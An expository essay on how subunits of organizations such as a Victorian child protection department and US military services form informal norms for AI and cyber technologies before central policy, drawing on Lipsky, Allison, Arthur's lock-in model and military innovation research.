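# How organizational subunits set AI norms before central policy exists

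## Subunits, informal norms and the time before policy

Large organizations rarely have rules ready when a new technology arrives. Some part of the organization starts using it and works out what counts as sensible use, and a written policy follows months or years later. Political scientists and historians have studied this process in armed forces that took up aircraft carriers, nuclear missiles and cyber operations. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence (AI) in armed forces, public agencies and the companies that build it: how far do the first users set the norms that everyone else later works under?

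A case from Australia shows how such a practice can begin. In 2023 a child protection worker in the state of Victoria used ChatGPT to help draft a report that the Children's Court needed to decide how to protect a young child. A team manager reviewed and approved it. About a week later a departmental lawyer noticed odd language and a weak assessment of risk. The report treated a doll as evidence against the father in one place and as an age-appropriate toy, listed among the parents' strengths, in another. The department withdrew and replaced the report, and the errors did not change the court's decisions.

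The details come from *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the state's privacy regulator. Colleagues said the team had known about the worker's use of ChatGPT for three or four months, possibly longer, and that the worker had shown others how to do it, typing in clients' names. The worker admitted to about one month of regular use, to save time and make the writing look more professional. No colleague admitted to using it. Senior staff then reviewed all 796 cases the work unit had handled in a year and found signs of ChatGPT in 100. That count is uncertain because the department could not see what anyone had typed. The reviewers relied on clues such as American spelling and gushing praise of parents, and they sometimes disagreed about whether a bad passage came from a chatbot or from the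 unit's generally poor casework.

A *subunit* is a part of a larger organization with its own tasks, staff and habits, such as the worker's unit in this case. *Headquarters* is whoever has formal authority over all the subunits, here the leadership of the Department of Families, Fairness and Housing, which employed about 7,000 people. A *central policy* is a written rule from headquarters that binds every subunit. A *local practice* is a way of working that a subunit has adopted without a central policy requiring it. Drafting with ChatGPT was probably a local practice in this unit.

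A *de facto norm* is a local practice that people have also come to treat as normal and acceptable, although no one formally decided it. The evidence for a norm in Victoria is weaker. Open demonstrations and months without a complaint suggest that colleagues saw nothing very wrong with the practice, but they may just have minded their own business.

### No policy, a vague policy, an ignored policy

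The department argued that it did have rules. It cited its Acceptable Use of Technology Policy, several provisions of which the worker had breached, as well as its online privacy training, its code of conduct and three sessions for managers in May 2023 that had touched on the risks of generative AI. OVIC disagreed, saying the department could not expect staff to work out from general material whether or how they could use a tool as new as ChatGPT. The department saw the worker's conduct as disobedience, an interpretation that clearly served its interests, while OVIC saw a gap in the rules.

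Three situations are easy to confuse here, and the Victorian department passed through at least two of them.

Until late October 2023, the organization had no policy on generative AI, only general rules on technology and privacy. Teams had to decide for themselves whether they could use ChatGPT for case notes.

On 25 October 2023 the department issued guidance, but the resulting policy was vague. It strictly barred staff from entering client or case information into public tools and from using those tools for child protection queries. But it also told staff to do their own risk assessment, weighing benefits against risks, which in practice returned the decision to the teams. OVIC judged that this instruction left the strict parts "somewhat watered-down", and found no evidence that the department had trained anyone to make such an assessment.

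The clear policy came in September 2024, when OVIC ordered the department to ban these tools for child protection staff and to block the websites until November 2026. Anyone in child protection who drafts a court report with ChatGPT after that, for example on a private phone, is ignoring that policy.

The idea that subunits set norms is strongest where policy is absent or vague. The subunit then settles a question that headquarters left open, and its answer may be the only one available when headquarters writes a policy. Where people ignore a clear rule, the task is to explain temptation and weak enforcement. The practice also tends to stay hidden, so later rule-writers cannot easily build on it. An often-ignored rule can still collapse eventually, but through a different, slower process. The common term *shadow use*, meaning use of a tool for work without approval or without the organization's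 knowledge, blurs the distinction because it covers all three situations.

Wider rules followed the scandal, and by June 2026 OVIC had guidance for the whole Victorian public sector on publicly available AI tools, and separate guidance on the versions that agencies buy for use in a secure environment.

### Why subunits get ahead

The simplest reason is that subunits meet the problem first. A child protection worker has a report due and access to a free website, and headquarters may not know there is anything to decide. The Victorian department's logs showed that nearly 900 employees, almost 13 per cent of the workforce, had opened ChatGPT between July and December 2023. In April 2024 its chief information officer wrote to all of them to ask what they used it for, and ten replied. Police chiefs can be just as badly informed. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary in England and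 Wales, reported in the letter *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* that the head of West Midlands Police had denied that AI was used in a document, while someone else in the force traced a false claim in it to Microsoft Copilot.

Subunits also hold expertise that headquarters lacks. In the military cases, this often includes knowledge of the technology itself. In Victoria, the unit was expected to know child protection work, but nobody had taught its staff how a chatbot produces text or where it goes wrong. A subunit can therefore act before headquarters does without understanding the technology.

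Staff with caseloads can't wait a year for headquarters to decide on a policy. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) builds a theory of public services on this pressure. Street-level bureaucrats are public employees, such as teachers, police officers, social workers and judges, who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over what happens to them. They have too many clients and too few resources, so they invent routines to cope. Lipsky argued that these routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". For a family that deals with the state through the social worker who writes its court report, that social worker's usual practice is the policy.

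In Lipsky's account, this is possible because workers have a high degree of discretion and relative autonomy from the organization's authority. He also noted that legislators and senior administrators still set benefit levels, eligibility categories and the main rules, and that professional norms limit workers' discretion as well. The use of ChatGPT in Victoria fits this account well, since it changed how workers wrote up cases but not the legal test for protecting a child.

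Lipsky's theory only partly explains subunit norms. He mostly added up individual decisions, with workers coping in similar ways because they face similar conditions. A subunit norm also requires people to watch each other and come to agree on what is normal. Nor does the theory transfer easily to a missile project office or a team of programmers, neither of which has a queue of clients.

In a 1969 article and the book *Essence of Decision* (1971), the American political scientist Graham Allison used the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to set out three models of how governments act. The familiar model treats a government as a single person choosing rationally. Another treats its actions as the result of bargaining among officials. The organizational process model, which is the relevant one here, treats government actions as the output of large organizations following routines.

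Hundreds of people need standard operating procedures to act together, and they have to learn and rehearse these in advance. Leaders facing a decision can choose, combine or trim existing procedures, but they cannot create a new one on the spot. China's leaders could consider entering the Korean War in 1950 only because they already had an army that could get there. Routines also affect which problems reach the leaders, and in what form. So for Allison, the best predictor of what an organization will do tomorrow is what it is doing today. Organizations learn gradually, and sharp change usually takes a crisis that brings in demands from outside. The Victorian department behaved much as this model would predict, issuing soft guidance on its own initiative and a ban only when a regulator ordered one.

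If Allison is right, the options available when headquarters starts writing AI policy always include what subunits have already learned to do. His model is less helpful on where new routines come from. He thought organizations search for solutions close to what they already do, which fits a worker who used a new tool to turn dot points into the paragraphs of an old form. But a few months' habit among colleagues is not yet the kind of procedure he had in mind.

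Bendor and Hammond (1992) examined the internal logic of all three of Allison's models in *Rethinking Allison's Models* and concluded that they "require substantial reformulation". That is a reason not to treat the organizational process model as a law. The argument about AI norms needs only a weaker version, in which existing routines make some policies easier to adopt and easier to think of than others. Allison himself offered his propositions as tendencies that hold to varying degrees in different cases.

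### What research on armed forces adds

Scholars of military innovation have spent some forty years on the related question of what makes an armed force change the way it fights. In 2006 Adam Grissom sorted their answers into four schools, which Griffin (2017) summarized in *Military Innovation Studies*.

- Civilian intervention. Barry Posen argued in 1984 that change comes when civilian leaders push from outside and find unconventional officers, whom he called mavericks, to work with inside. British air defence before the Second World War is one of his main cases.
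- Rivalry between services, a service being one of a country's armed forces, such as its army or navy. Competition between them shapes which weapons and missions each takes up. Much of this work concerns American weapons programmes in the Cold War.
- Rivalry within a service. For Stephen Rosen, writing in 1991, the branches of one service argue over what the next war will look like, and innovation succeeds when one side wins the argument for a "new theory of victory" and gathers wider support.
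- Culture. Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff held that senior leaders can drive innovation by reshaping an organization's culture, that an outside shock can force it, and that it can also come from copying other professional militaries.

In all four models of military innovation that Grissom reviewed, the decisive people are mostly at or near the top. Grissom complained that scholars knew far less about innovation that starts in field units, although there were plenty of examples. In the Spanish Civil War, German crews fired an 88-millimetre gun, designed to bring down aircraft, at tanks. An army review in 1937 dismissed the gun for that purpose, but it became one of the most feared anti-tank weapons of the Second World War.

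According to Grissom, this literature in practice counts a change as an innovation only if it makes a force better at fighting, so it leaves out bad habits. A theory of how local practices become policy has to cover bad practices too, such as the Victorian unit's habit.

Studies of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan filled part of Grissom's gap. Griffin lists research on how British troops adapted in Afghanistan and American troops in Iraq, along with doubts about how much of that adaptation lasted. Sergio Catignani found that when soldiers learned from each other through informal networks, the British army did not necessarily learn as an institution. Good improvisation by troops might even reduce the pressure on the institution to change. Nina Kollars, who studied soldiers turning trucks into armed escort vehicles, found networks that solved the immediate problem but left nothing permanent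 behind. These findings are evidence against assuming that headquarters will follow when units act.

*Evolving towards military innovation* (2023), a study of AI in the Australian Army, similarly concludes from the research since Grissom that a local adaptation typically needs a later, formal step from above before it spreads through the whole institution. It cites Horowitz and Pindyck's three-phase model, in which somebody invents a tactic or technology, it gains ground within the institution during an incubation period, and leaders then implement it from the top. The study's own evidence is interviews with 17 serving officers and one defence civil servant about using AI for command and control. The officers' attitudes to automation traced back to their shared experience of earlier digital systems. The sample is small and the interviews were mostly about future technology, but they suggest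 that an AI practice starts to incubate before the AI arrives.

### The claim as a chain

No established theory connects these bodies of work to AI. Together they suggest a sequence of five steps, but whether real cases follow it is an open question.

1. A gap in guidance. Headquarters has no policy on the technology, or one so loose that subunits must decide for themselves.
2. A local practice. At least one subunit settles on a way of using it.
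3. Something that fixes the practice. This could be training, equipment, careers, contracts or habit, anything that makes the practice costly to change (economists call the result lock-in).
4. Spread. Other subunits copy the practice, or people take it with them when they change jobs.
5. A response from headquarters, which adopts the practice, forbids it, or replaces it, perhaps with a tool of its own, as the US Defense Department did with its chatbot platform GenAI.mil.

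The sequence resembles Horowitz and Pindyck's, except that it can end in a ban. It also involves a stronger claim, that headquarters would have responded differently if the subunits had acted differently. If headquarters would have written the same rule anyway, the earlier steps do not explain the policy.

The Victorian case shows only part of this chain. The gap and the response are clear, although a regulator had to force the response. A local practice probably existed, but there is little sign that anything entrenched it, since it relied on a free website and saved some typing. Nobody has shown that the habit spread from one team to another. Nearly 900 people across the department opened ChatGPT, but each of them could have heard of it from the news. Child protection staff lost only a convenience when the ban came. Complying would have been much harder if the department had already trained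 its recruits on the tool and built its case system around it.

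## Why an early practice becomes hard to change

Training courses and linked software make a ban on a tool harder to obey, and they make the tool more attractive to each new member of staff. Economists say an option has increasing returns when it offers more to the next person as more people take it up. Increasing returns can keep a practice going long after the reasons for choosing it have disappeared.

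Suppose a police intelligence team starts using an AI tool, A, to summarize witness statements, though a rival tool, B, would do the job about as well. The first analyst spends a frustrating week getting A to run on the force's computers and finding out which instructions produce a usable summary. The second analyst copies those instructions and can ask the first for help. By the time a tenth arrives, the team has a half-day training session and a searchable store of old summaries, all in A's layout. The IT department has written a small program that feeds A's output into the case system. Supervisors have learned where A tends to make mistakes, so they can check its summaries faster than B's. A newcomer may still prefer B, but would have to use it without the training, the shared instructions, the link to the case system or the faster checks.

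The political scientist Paul Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, takes four general sources of increasing returns from the economist W. Brian Arthur: high set-up costs, learning through use, the benefits of doing what others do, and expectations. The police example already contains all but expectations. If analysts expect the force to standardize on A, they choose A now to avoid ending up with the wrong tool, and so help to make it the standard.

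### Arthur's model of two technologies

Arthur turned the idea into a small model, which he published as Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. People arrive one at a time, and each chooses technology A or technology B once and for good. They come in two types, equally common and in random order. Type R leans towards A and type S towards B. Each person's payoff is a fixed amount, which depends on type, plus a gain for every earlier adopter of the same technology. For a person of type S:

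- payoff from A = a + s × (number already on A)
- payoff from B = b + s × (number already on B)

Here a and b are the fixed values and s is the gain per earlier adopter. Because b is larger than a, the first S person to arrive chooses B. But S people start choosing A once A's lead over B exceeds (b − a) / s.

Suppose type R people value A at 10 and B at 8, type S people value A at 8 and B at 10, and each earlier adopter of an option adds 0.1 to its value. The critical lead is then 2 / 0.1, or 20 users. An S person who arrives when A has 15 users and B has 5 values A at 9.5 and B at 10.5, and picks B. An S person who arrives when A has 31 users and B has 10 values A at 11.1 and B at 11, and picks A. R people already prefer A, so everyone who arrives after that picks A and its lead keeps growing. If B gets more than 20 users ahead instead, everyone picks B.

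Until one side crosses that line, each arrival moves A's lead up or down by one, as if by coin toss. One side eventually crosses it, after somewhat more than 400 arrivals on average with these numbers, and A and B are equally likely to win. Even someone who knew everyone's preferences exactly couldn't predict which would win.

In an organization the order of arrival is hardly random, because the first users usually belong to one subunit and do similar work, so they are likely to want similar things. If the first ten people are all type R, A goes on to win about three times in four. If the first 21 are, A has won before anyone of type S has had a choice. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the article, describes something close to this as the most common case in practice. A technology suits the conditions of its day, but by the time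 they change, users and the machinery around it have adapted to it. One of its examples is FORTRAN, a programming language of the 1950s.

Not every technology works this way. Arthur points out that hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as it spreads because the best dam sites are used first. An AI tool with a fixed allotment of computing power might similarly slow down with each new user.

### What an order from headquarters can do

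In Arthur's model, people cannot switch tools and no one gives orders. To include headquarters, the model has to allow switching and let people benefit from everyone currently using the same tool, including those who adopted it after them.

Suppose 31 type R people chose A and 10 type S people chose B. A's lead is now 21, so the next 29 people, all type S, choose A. That puts 60 people on A and 10 on B, although 39 of the 70 would prefer B if both tools were equally popular.

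| | Now | Everyone on A | Everyone on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 type R users, now on A | 16 | 17 | 15 |
| 29 type S users, now on A | 14 | 15 | 17 |
| 10 type S users, now on B | 11 | 15 | 17 |
| Total for all 70 | 1,012 | 1,112 | 1,128 |

An S user on A who moves to B alone drops from 14 to 11.1. Even if all 29 S users on A moved together, each would get only 13.9. B is better for them only if the R users move too, and the R users have no reason to, since they would drop from 16 to 15. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (2000), the economic historian Paul David uses "lock-in" for this kind of situation, which sustains itself until an outside force or shock disturbs it.

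Headquarters can be the outside force. If it orders all 70 people onto B, the payoff to each S user on A rises from 14 to 17, and the total payoff rises too. But the order leaves 31 people worse off, and they will resist it. In this example they are the pioneers, who know the tool best and whom headquarters would naturally consult about the policy.

Ordering everyone to use A leaves no one worse off. It makes ten people switch instead of 60, and the total is only 16 points lower than with the other tool. If retraining takes one point from each person who switches, A becomes the better choice overall. So even a well-informed and fair-minded headquarters could endorse the first subunit's choice, even though most people in the organization would have preferred the other tool at the start.

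Encouragement short of an order has little effect unless it comes early. A half-point bonus for choosing B, offered from the first day, raises B's chance of winning from 50 to about 62 per cent. Once 60 people use A and 10 use B, the same bonus changes nobody's choice, because an S user would need almost three points to choose B on their own. Arthur likewise concluded that governments wanting to favour one technology should intervene at the outset.

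Successful joint switches tend to be ones that require few resources. Pierson cites Britain's official move to metric units, where the main difficulty was getting everyone to change at the same time. He is much less confident that governments will order a switch when the change itself requires a lot of resources.

### The people who depend on a practice

In the example, each R user loses only one point, but in a real organization some of them would also have built careers on A. Pierson argues that once an arrangement exists, people invest in specialized skills, working relationships and even identities that fit it, which gives them more to lose by leaving. He avoids calling these investments "sunk costs" because economists use that term for money that is gone and should not affect the next decision, whereas a skill stays useful as long as the arrangement lasts.

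His argument suggests who will defend an AI tool in a subunit. The analyst who became its trainer may owe a promotion to it, and a section head may have a budget line for it and two staff whose job is to keep it running. These people can keep defending the tool even after it loses any advantage it once had.

Shared ways of communicating also make an early practice harder to change. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compares an organization's information channels and codes to durable equipment. Abbreviations, report formats and hand signals take time to learn and are of little use to anyone who does not share them. The routines of an aircraft carrier's deck crew are an example.

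Pierson also thinks politics is more prone to lock-in than markets are, and several of his reasons apply to public agencies and armed forces.

People who hold authority can use it to rewrite the rules in their favour, turning a small advantage into a larger one. For example, if only one subunit has experienced AI users, it might get the seats on the committee that drafts the AI policy.

It is hard to see how well a practice performs. A shop that sells bad goods loses customers, but a team whose AI summaries leave out important facts may never find out. People also tend to filter out evidence that conflicts with their beliefs.

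Leaders in short postings are tempted to leave an existing practice alone. A commander with two years in post would have to manage the disruption of changing it, while a successor would get the benefit. Similarly, in 1981 David Stockman, the US budget director, declined to use political capital on Social Security's long-term finances because they were "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

Pierson expects companies to be less prone to lock-in because their owners have clear lines of authority and are usually in a strong position to reorganize. If so, lock-in would be weaker in AI companies than in armies, though he was writing about firms in general, long before any of them had an AI policy.

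### Is harmful lock-in rare?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1995) accept that early choices have lasting effects but dispute that markets often get stuck with something worse. They separate three situations that discussions of path dependence tend to confuse. An early choice can persist and do no harm, like parting one's hair on the left. It can turn out badly in a way nobody could have known at the time. Or people can end up with the worse option even though they could have known that another was better and could feasibly have had it. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only the third situation really challenges standard economics, and that it should be rare because whoever spots the mistake can make money by fixing it.

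In one example, firms choose between two sites for a cluster. Every firm would like to arrive last, when the cluster is already thriving. But the landowner at the better site expects higher rents in the long run and can afford to pay the first firms to come. Patents and brands give the owner of a technology a similar reason to subsidize early users.

The video recorder is their main historical case. Sony's Betamax went on sale in 1975 and had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years. VHS machines arrived in the summer of 1977 with a longer playing time and were outselling Betamax within months. The four *Consumer Reports* reviews they cite give little support to the common story that the better format lost. VHS had the better picture in two, Betamax in one, and the fourth found no difference. So Betamax's head start did not stop buyers from choosing the format they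 preferred. In Arthur's model, though, the market may not have been near the point of no return in 1977, when most households had yet to buy a recorder.

The best-known example of an early practice that became hard to change is the typewriter keyboard, but the evidence is disputed. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) presented the QWERTY layout as an inferior standard that survived because typists, employers and manufacturers had all adapted to it. Liebowitz and Margolis disputed the evidence in 1990, and *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) argued that the layout came from creative design and a deliberate business strategy. These disputes make QWERTY a poor case to build a theory on. *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect* (Klein, 2009) quotes a laboratory experiment in which people chose between competing platforms. In sixty runs they never got stuck on the inferior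 one, even when it had a large head start. However, the participants had no pensions or promotions that depended on the losing platform.

David replied that the critics count lock-in as serious only if everyone would still gain after paying the whole cost of moving, a situation sensible people would rarely stay in for long. But the cost of moving is partly a result of the earlier choice. He also thinks the damage usually shows up as a series of repairs rather than one spectacular failure. Before 2000, for example, organizations spent heavily on fixing software that stored years in two digits, and economists recorded the spending as productive investment.

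Pierson's reply matters more for government. Nobody can patent a better procurement rule or raise venture capital to replace a badly run agency, so the profit motive that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on is mostly missing there. In a later survey, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for harmful lock-in in private markets, but acknowledged that "in nonmarket contexts less is known".

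Headquarters complicates both replies. Like the landowner, it has an interest in the overall result and can pay for people to retrain, which favours the sceptics. But it often can't correct its subunits' mistakes because it doesn't know what they are doing, as with the chief constable who denied that AI was used in a document.

Most of this dispute concerns whether lock-in does harm. The argument about subunits requires only that early practices last long enough to affect central policy, and Liebowitz and Margolis agree that early choices often have lasting consequences. Claiming that an entrenched AI practice is also a bad one would require showing what the better alternative was and who could have known about it.

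### Signs that separate lock-in from habit

Widespread use is weak evidence of lock-in, because even a common habit can disappear quickly. The US armed forces, for example, closed local chatbots that people were using. Better evidence is what else would have to change if the practice stopped. Puffert's encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives three conditions that David used: parts that depend on each other, benefits from common use, and investments that are hard to reverse. In an organization, these conditions should leave signs that an outsider can look for.

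- Contracts. The supplier has a commitment of several years, charges for early exit, or holds the records in a format that other software can't read.
- Training courses. The practice has a syllabus and instructors, and new recruits learn it as a matter of course. In Victoria a colleague showed others how to do it at a desk.
- Equipment design. Other software takes the tool's output as its input, or engineers have designed a vehicle, console or control room on the assumption that crews will work in this way.
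- Promotion rules. Job descriptions ask for experience with the practice, a qualification in it counts towards advancement, or some posts exist only to run it.
- Budgets. The practice has its own line in the accounts and a manager who has to defend that line every year.
- Outside expectations. Auditors, courts or allied forces have arranged their own work around what the subunit produces.

The date of each sign matters as much as the sign itself. A training course that a subunit set up before any central policy existed may help to explain the policy, while one that headquarters set up afterwards is probably a result of it.

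Staff skills probably tie an organization to a particular AI product less than they did with older machines, because someone who has learned to instruct one chatbot in plain English can instruct another with little retraining. Stored records, linked software and rules about who checks the output are more likely to keep the organization with that product.

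## How a unit's previous work shapes its use of a new technology: military cyber operations

Contracts, training and stored records help explain why a practice lasts, but not why a unit adopted it. The US military's use of computer networks is a good case for studying that question. The Army, Navy and Air Force began using networks at about the same time, and by the mid-1990s their officers disagreed about what networks meant for war.

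White's Harvard dissertation, *Subcultural Influence on Military Innovation* (2019), traces how the three services arrived at different cyber doctrines. Doctrine is a military organization's official written account of how it fights. White attributes the differences to *subcultures*, meaning the experience and assumptions shared by one professional group in a larger organization, such as the signals intelligence officers who intercept foreign communications.

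White argues that a group's past work limits the options it considers when a new problem turns up. A signals intelligence officer who gets into an enemy network will probably think first of listening. An electronic warfare officer, whose job is jamming radars, may think of shutting the network down. A communications officer, used to keeping radios and telephones working, will worry about keeping networks running. These are all reasonable ideas, but in this account nobody lists all the options before choosing one.

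The effect is stronger when guidance from above is unclear, because each group then has more room to act on its own interpretation. Doctrine grows out of bargaining between the groups rather than from a plan. White argues that, over time, the service resolves the tension in a way that suits its broader mission and dominant culture. The Army's dominant culture is that of the combat branches, such as infantry and armour, which supply most of its senior leaders.

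Allison also expected organizations to look for solutions close to what they already do. White's more specific version predicts that a single organization will produce several such solutions at once, and it suggests which will survive. The surviving solution need not come from the group that understands the technology best. By analogy, a police intelligence team might use a new chatbot to sift reports while the press office uses it to write, and the force's eventual policy would lean towards whatever suits the officers in charge.

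### What each service took cyberspace to be

In 1992 the Defense Department issued a top secret directive on "information warfare". It covered methods such as jamming, deception and bombing command posts, but contained little or nothing about attacks through computer networks. All three services responded by reorganizing their existing intelligence units, roughly as White's theory would predict.

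Air Force officers were the most willing to treat information as a new place to fight. In 1995 the service's leaders signed the preface to a paper by Major Andrew Weaver, a former weapons operator, who argued that information was a realm like air and that wrecking a telephone exchange's software could achieve the same result as bombing it. That year the Air Force also ordered the creation of the 609th Information Warfare Squadron, under a fighter pilot, Colonel Walter Rhoads. In 1994 Rhoads had directed planning for an American intervention in Haiti, where the air defences communicated by phone. A junior officer who had once hacked phone systems to make free calls worked out how to tie up every line in the country. The intervention did not go ahead as planned because negotiators persuaded the military rulers to step down. Only five of the 609th's first ten members had a background in computers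 or networking, and the team began with a three-day course.

Naval officers tended to doubt that cyberspace was a place. One intelligence officer thought people could no more fight in it than walk around inside a Picasso. Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski, the Navy's most influential writer on the subject, saw networks as a way to connect ships, submarines and aircraft, much as they had connected the branches of American companies. The Navy's codebreakers, who had enjoyed special standing since the Battle of Midway in 1942, regarded cyber operations as part of codebreaking. Navy leaders rejected a study group's 2008 recommendation to create a separate community of cyber warriors, and the codebreakers agreed with them.

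The Army's 1996 field manual described a "global information environment" around the land battle and did not treat information as a domain like land, sea or air. The Army's main new unit, the Land Information Warfare Activity, grew from 55 people in 1995 to about 250 by October 1997. It sent teams to help commanders plan but did not carry out operations itself. The Army promoted officers for leading troops, so it struggled to develop technical specialists. By the mid-2000s, one battalion responsible for network operations had eight active-duty soldiers and about 190 contractors.

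This record fits White's theory well, with one complication. The ideas that distinguished the Air Force came from a fighter pilot and a weapons operator as much as from the intelligence staff who knew the technology. The dominant culture therefore influenced the argument from the beginning, through the choice of who would lead the new unit, and not only at the end. The Air Force closed the squadron in 1998 for a more ordinary reason, to save money and posts, and gave most of its work to an intelligence agency.

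The services' doctrines grew more alike in the 2000s, once cyber operations became a major joint activity, carried out by several services under a single commander. This is consistent with White's view that subcultures matter most when there is little guidance.

Groups do not always reach a settlement, though. *The Organizational Determinants of Military Doctrine* (White, 2022) traces the Army's attempts to define the role of information in war, from "command, control, and communications countermeasures" in 1981 to "information advantage" in 2020, the seventh change of terms in under four decades. By the middle of the post-9/11 wars, the Army's information specialists disagreed so deeply that reform stalled. The Army had reorganized itself in the 1990s to give information a larger role, and the groups that emerged from that reorganization later obstructed further change. White's earlier account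 suggests that the dominant culture eventually decides, but in this case no group managed to do so for at least several decades.

### Hunting intruders and patching machines

Each service was also divided between people who looked for intruders and people who maintained the computers. This division has probably had larger consequences than the disagreement over what to call cyberspace.

Breaking into computers was intelligence work from early on. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, American intelligence organizations sent "tiger teams" to test the security of the best systems available, and the teams always got in. Computer scientists had publicly raised the problem of computers' vulnerability to break-ins at a conference in 1967. In the 1980s the Navy, the Air Force and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, sponsored research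 on software that watches a network for suspicious activity. After a self-copying program disrupted the internet in November 1988, emergency teams formed to deal with break-ins. When the services created information warfare units in the 1990s, they built on the intrusion-detection and emergency work already under way in their signals intelligence organizations.

Communications units installed and maintained the networks. They were responsible for much of what keeps intruders out, such as patching faulty software, managing passwords and configuring machines properly. Most of their members had little or no security training, and those in the Navy usually learned on the job. By the turn of the millennium, 28 Navy commands were developing and running their own computer systems.

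An exercise in June 1997 revealed weaknesses in both groups' work. About 25 people from the NSA broke into the computers of the US Pacific Command and several other headquarters. The exercise was scheduled for two weeks but ended after four days. Staff had given out passwords over the telephone or thrown them in the bin, and known software faults remained uncorrected. The intrusion-detection systems worked, but reports of the break-ins arrived two weeks late.

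The Pentagon responded with a small task force, which began work in December 1998 to direct the defence of all its networks. Officials from the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's shared networks, and from the Joint Staff's communications directorate wanted the task force to prevent break-ins as well as respond to them. The services resisted because they did not see prevention as warfighting. Of the 19 planned posts, ten were in operations, five in intelligence and four in communications. The task force's commander, General John Campbell, another fighter pilot, later explained that it needed people with operational experience to have any credibility with other war fighters, so he started with them and had them trained in the technology. In 1999 the head of its operations division stressed that it did not fix computers.

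Treating patching as second-class work became a de facto norm, apparently without anyone ordering it, and the written rules then developed around it. The joint doctrine for cyberspace, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff published in 2013 and reissued in 2018, covers offensive operations, defensive operations against threats that have already got in, and operations to run and secure the department's own networks. It does not rank them, and it describes the regular upkeep of networks as not routine. But careers followed the older distinction. When the Army created a cyber branch in 2014, it included attack and active defence but left the specialists who maintain networks in support fields. In the Navy, the officers who run networks had fewer chances of command than before.

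Lonergan and Snyder (2025), in *Cultural Change in Military Organizations*, cite Rebecca Slayton's argument that this warrior culture led the US military to put warfighting ahead of cybersecurity, which made it more vulnerable. There is good evidence that neglected upkeep did damage. In 1999, Air Force investigators examined the most serious intrusions of the previous year and found that most had happened because someone ignored a security policy or a warning. They could classify only 13 per cent as definitely unpreventable. In 2015, the Pentagon's leaders traced about 80 per cent of cyber incidents to users' poor habits, poor management of networks and data, or badly built networks. They set 11 tasks to address these problems, but seven were still unfinished in 2020, four years after the deadlines.

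It is harder to say how much of this is due to the low status of maintenance. The department also had old equipment that could not take the fixes, and its purchasing was spread over hundreds of offices. It had not made anyone responsible for completing several of the tasks in a related plan. Large companies with no warrior culture also fail to patch their software.

Training is a clearer example. The 609th Squadron required its members to work in defence for a time before they could attack, apparently treating defence as work for beginners. At a large Air Force exercise in 1998, its attackers obtained the day's flying orders before headquarters had sent them out. A National Research Council committee that observed the exercise noted that the NSA trains analysts in the opposite order, requiring them to break codes before they design any.

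### A new command made from old ones

US Cyber Command, the headquarters for American military cyber operations, began work in 2010 and took several of its basic features from the organizations merged into it.

Campbell's task force took on attack as well as defence in 2000. Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, split it in 2004, according to Warner's *US Cyber Command's First Decade*. The director of the NSA took charge of the offensive half and the director of the Defense Information Systems Agency took the defensive half, each alongside his existing job. In October 2008 the NSA discovered the first known breach of classified military networks, although the defensive task force was responsible for those networks. The NSA had a software fix within a day, which strengthened its case for running both halves. Robert Gates, Rumsfeld's successor, ordered the merger in June 2009 and said he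 preferred to have the new command at Fort Meade, beside the NSA.

The two organizations became one on 21 May 2010, according to U.S. Cyber Command's *Our History*, and the first commander, General Keith Alexander, continued to run the NSA. The next two commanders also held both jobs, and all three came with long experience in intelligence. At first the NSA also supplied people, equipment and other resources (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The new command needed the help because it began with just over 500 posts, and planners expected its headquarters to need more than 900 within two years.

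The NSA influenced the services through training as well as borrowed staff. It had mature schools and certificates when the services had few of their own, so the Army used NSA courses while it developed its own. Both the training and the equipment tied the newcomers to an established way of working.

Cyber Command's early public caution about attack may be part of the same inheritance. Armed forces usually favour the offensive, yet for years many of the command's senior officers publicly expressed scepticism about using cyber force. An intelligence agency depends on access that its targets do not know about, and an attack can reveal that access. One civilian at the Army's cyber school told Lonergan and Snyder that the NSA's priorities were secrecy, collecting intelligence and taking minimal risk. Cyber Command also spent its first eight years under Strategic Command, which is responsible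 for nuclear weapons and whose officers spend their careers thinking about deterrence and escalation. Cyber Command kept using the language of both communities in its public statements even after it gained more independence and moved towards a more offensive strategy.

The White House also urged caution. In late 2012 President Obama approved a directive requiring the government to take the least action necessary against cyber threats and to prefer defence and law enforcement. After that, a general who urged restraint might have been following instructions or expressing a habit from intelligence work, and it is rarely possible to tell which from a public speech. Habit seems a better explanation for restraint in the years before the directive.

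Restraint was fairly easy to abandon. At a NATO conference in May 2025, Emily Goldman, a senior NSA strategist, announced a more proactive approach, which RUSI's *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* describes as a move away from restraint. Her position at the NSA suggests that intelligence work does not always go with caution. In *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat*, Ferren wrote that the administration's forthcoming strategy would centre on offensive operations, and criticized it for treating attack as the main solution. He co-wrote the previous administration's 2023 strategy, so he is not a neutral observer. Still, the direction of the change is clear, and political leaders could set it without first rebuilding the command.

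### The Army's cyber branch

The Army normally fits a new technology into its existing structure. Each officer trains in and identifies with a branch, a professional group such as infantry or artillery. After the Second World War the Army turned its cavalry branch into the armour branch, and it didn't give its own aviators a branch until almost four decades after the Air Force became a separate service in 1947. But in 2014, only ten years after the military first called cyberspace a domain of war, the Army created a new branch for cyber. It could instead have left its cyber experts in the signal corps and military intelligence, or created a speciality for officers to join in mid-career.

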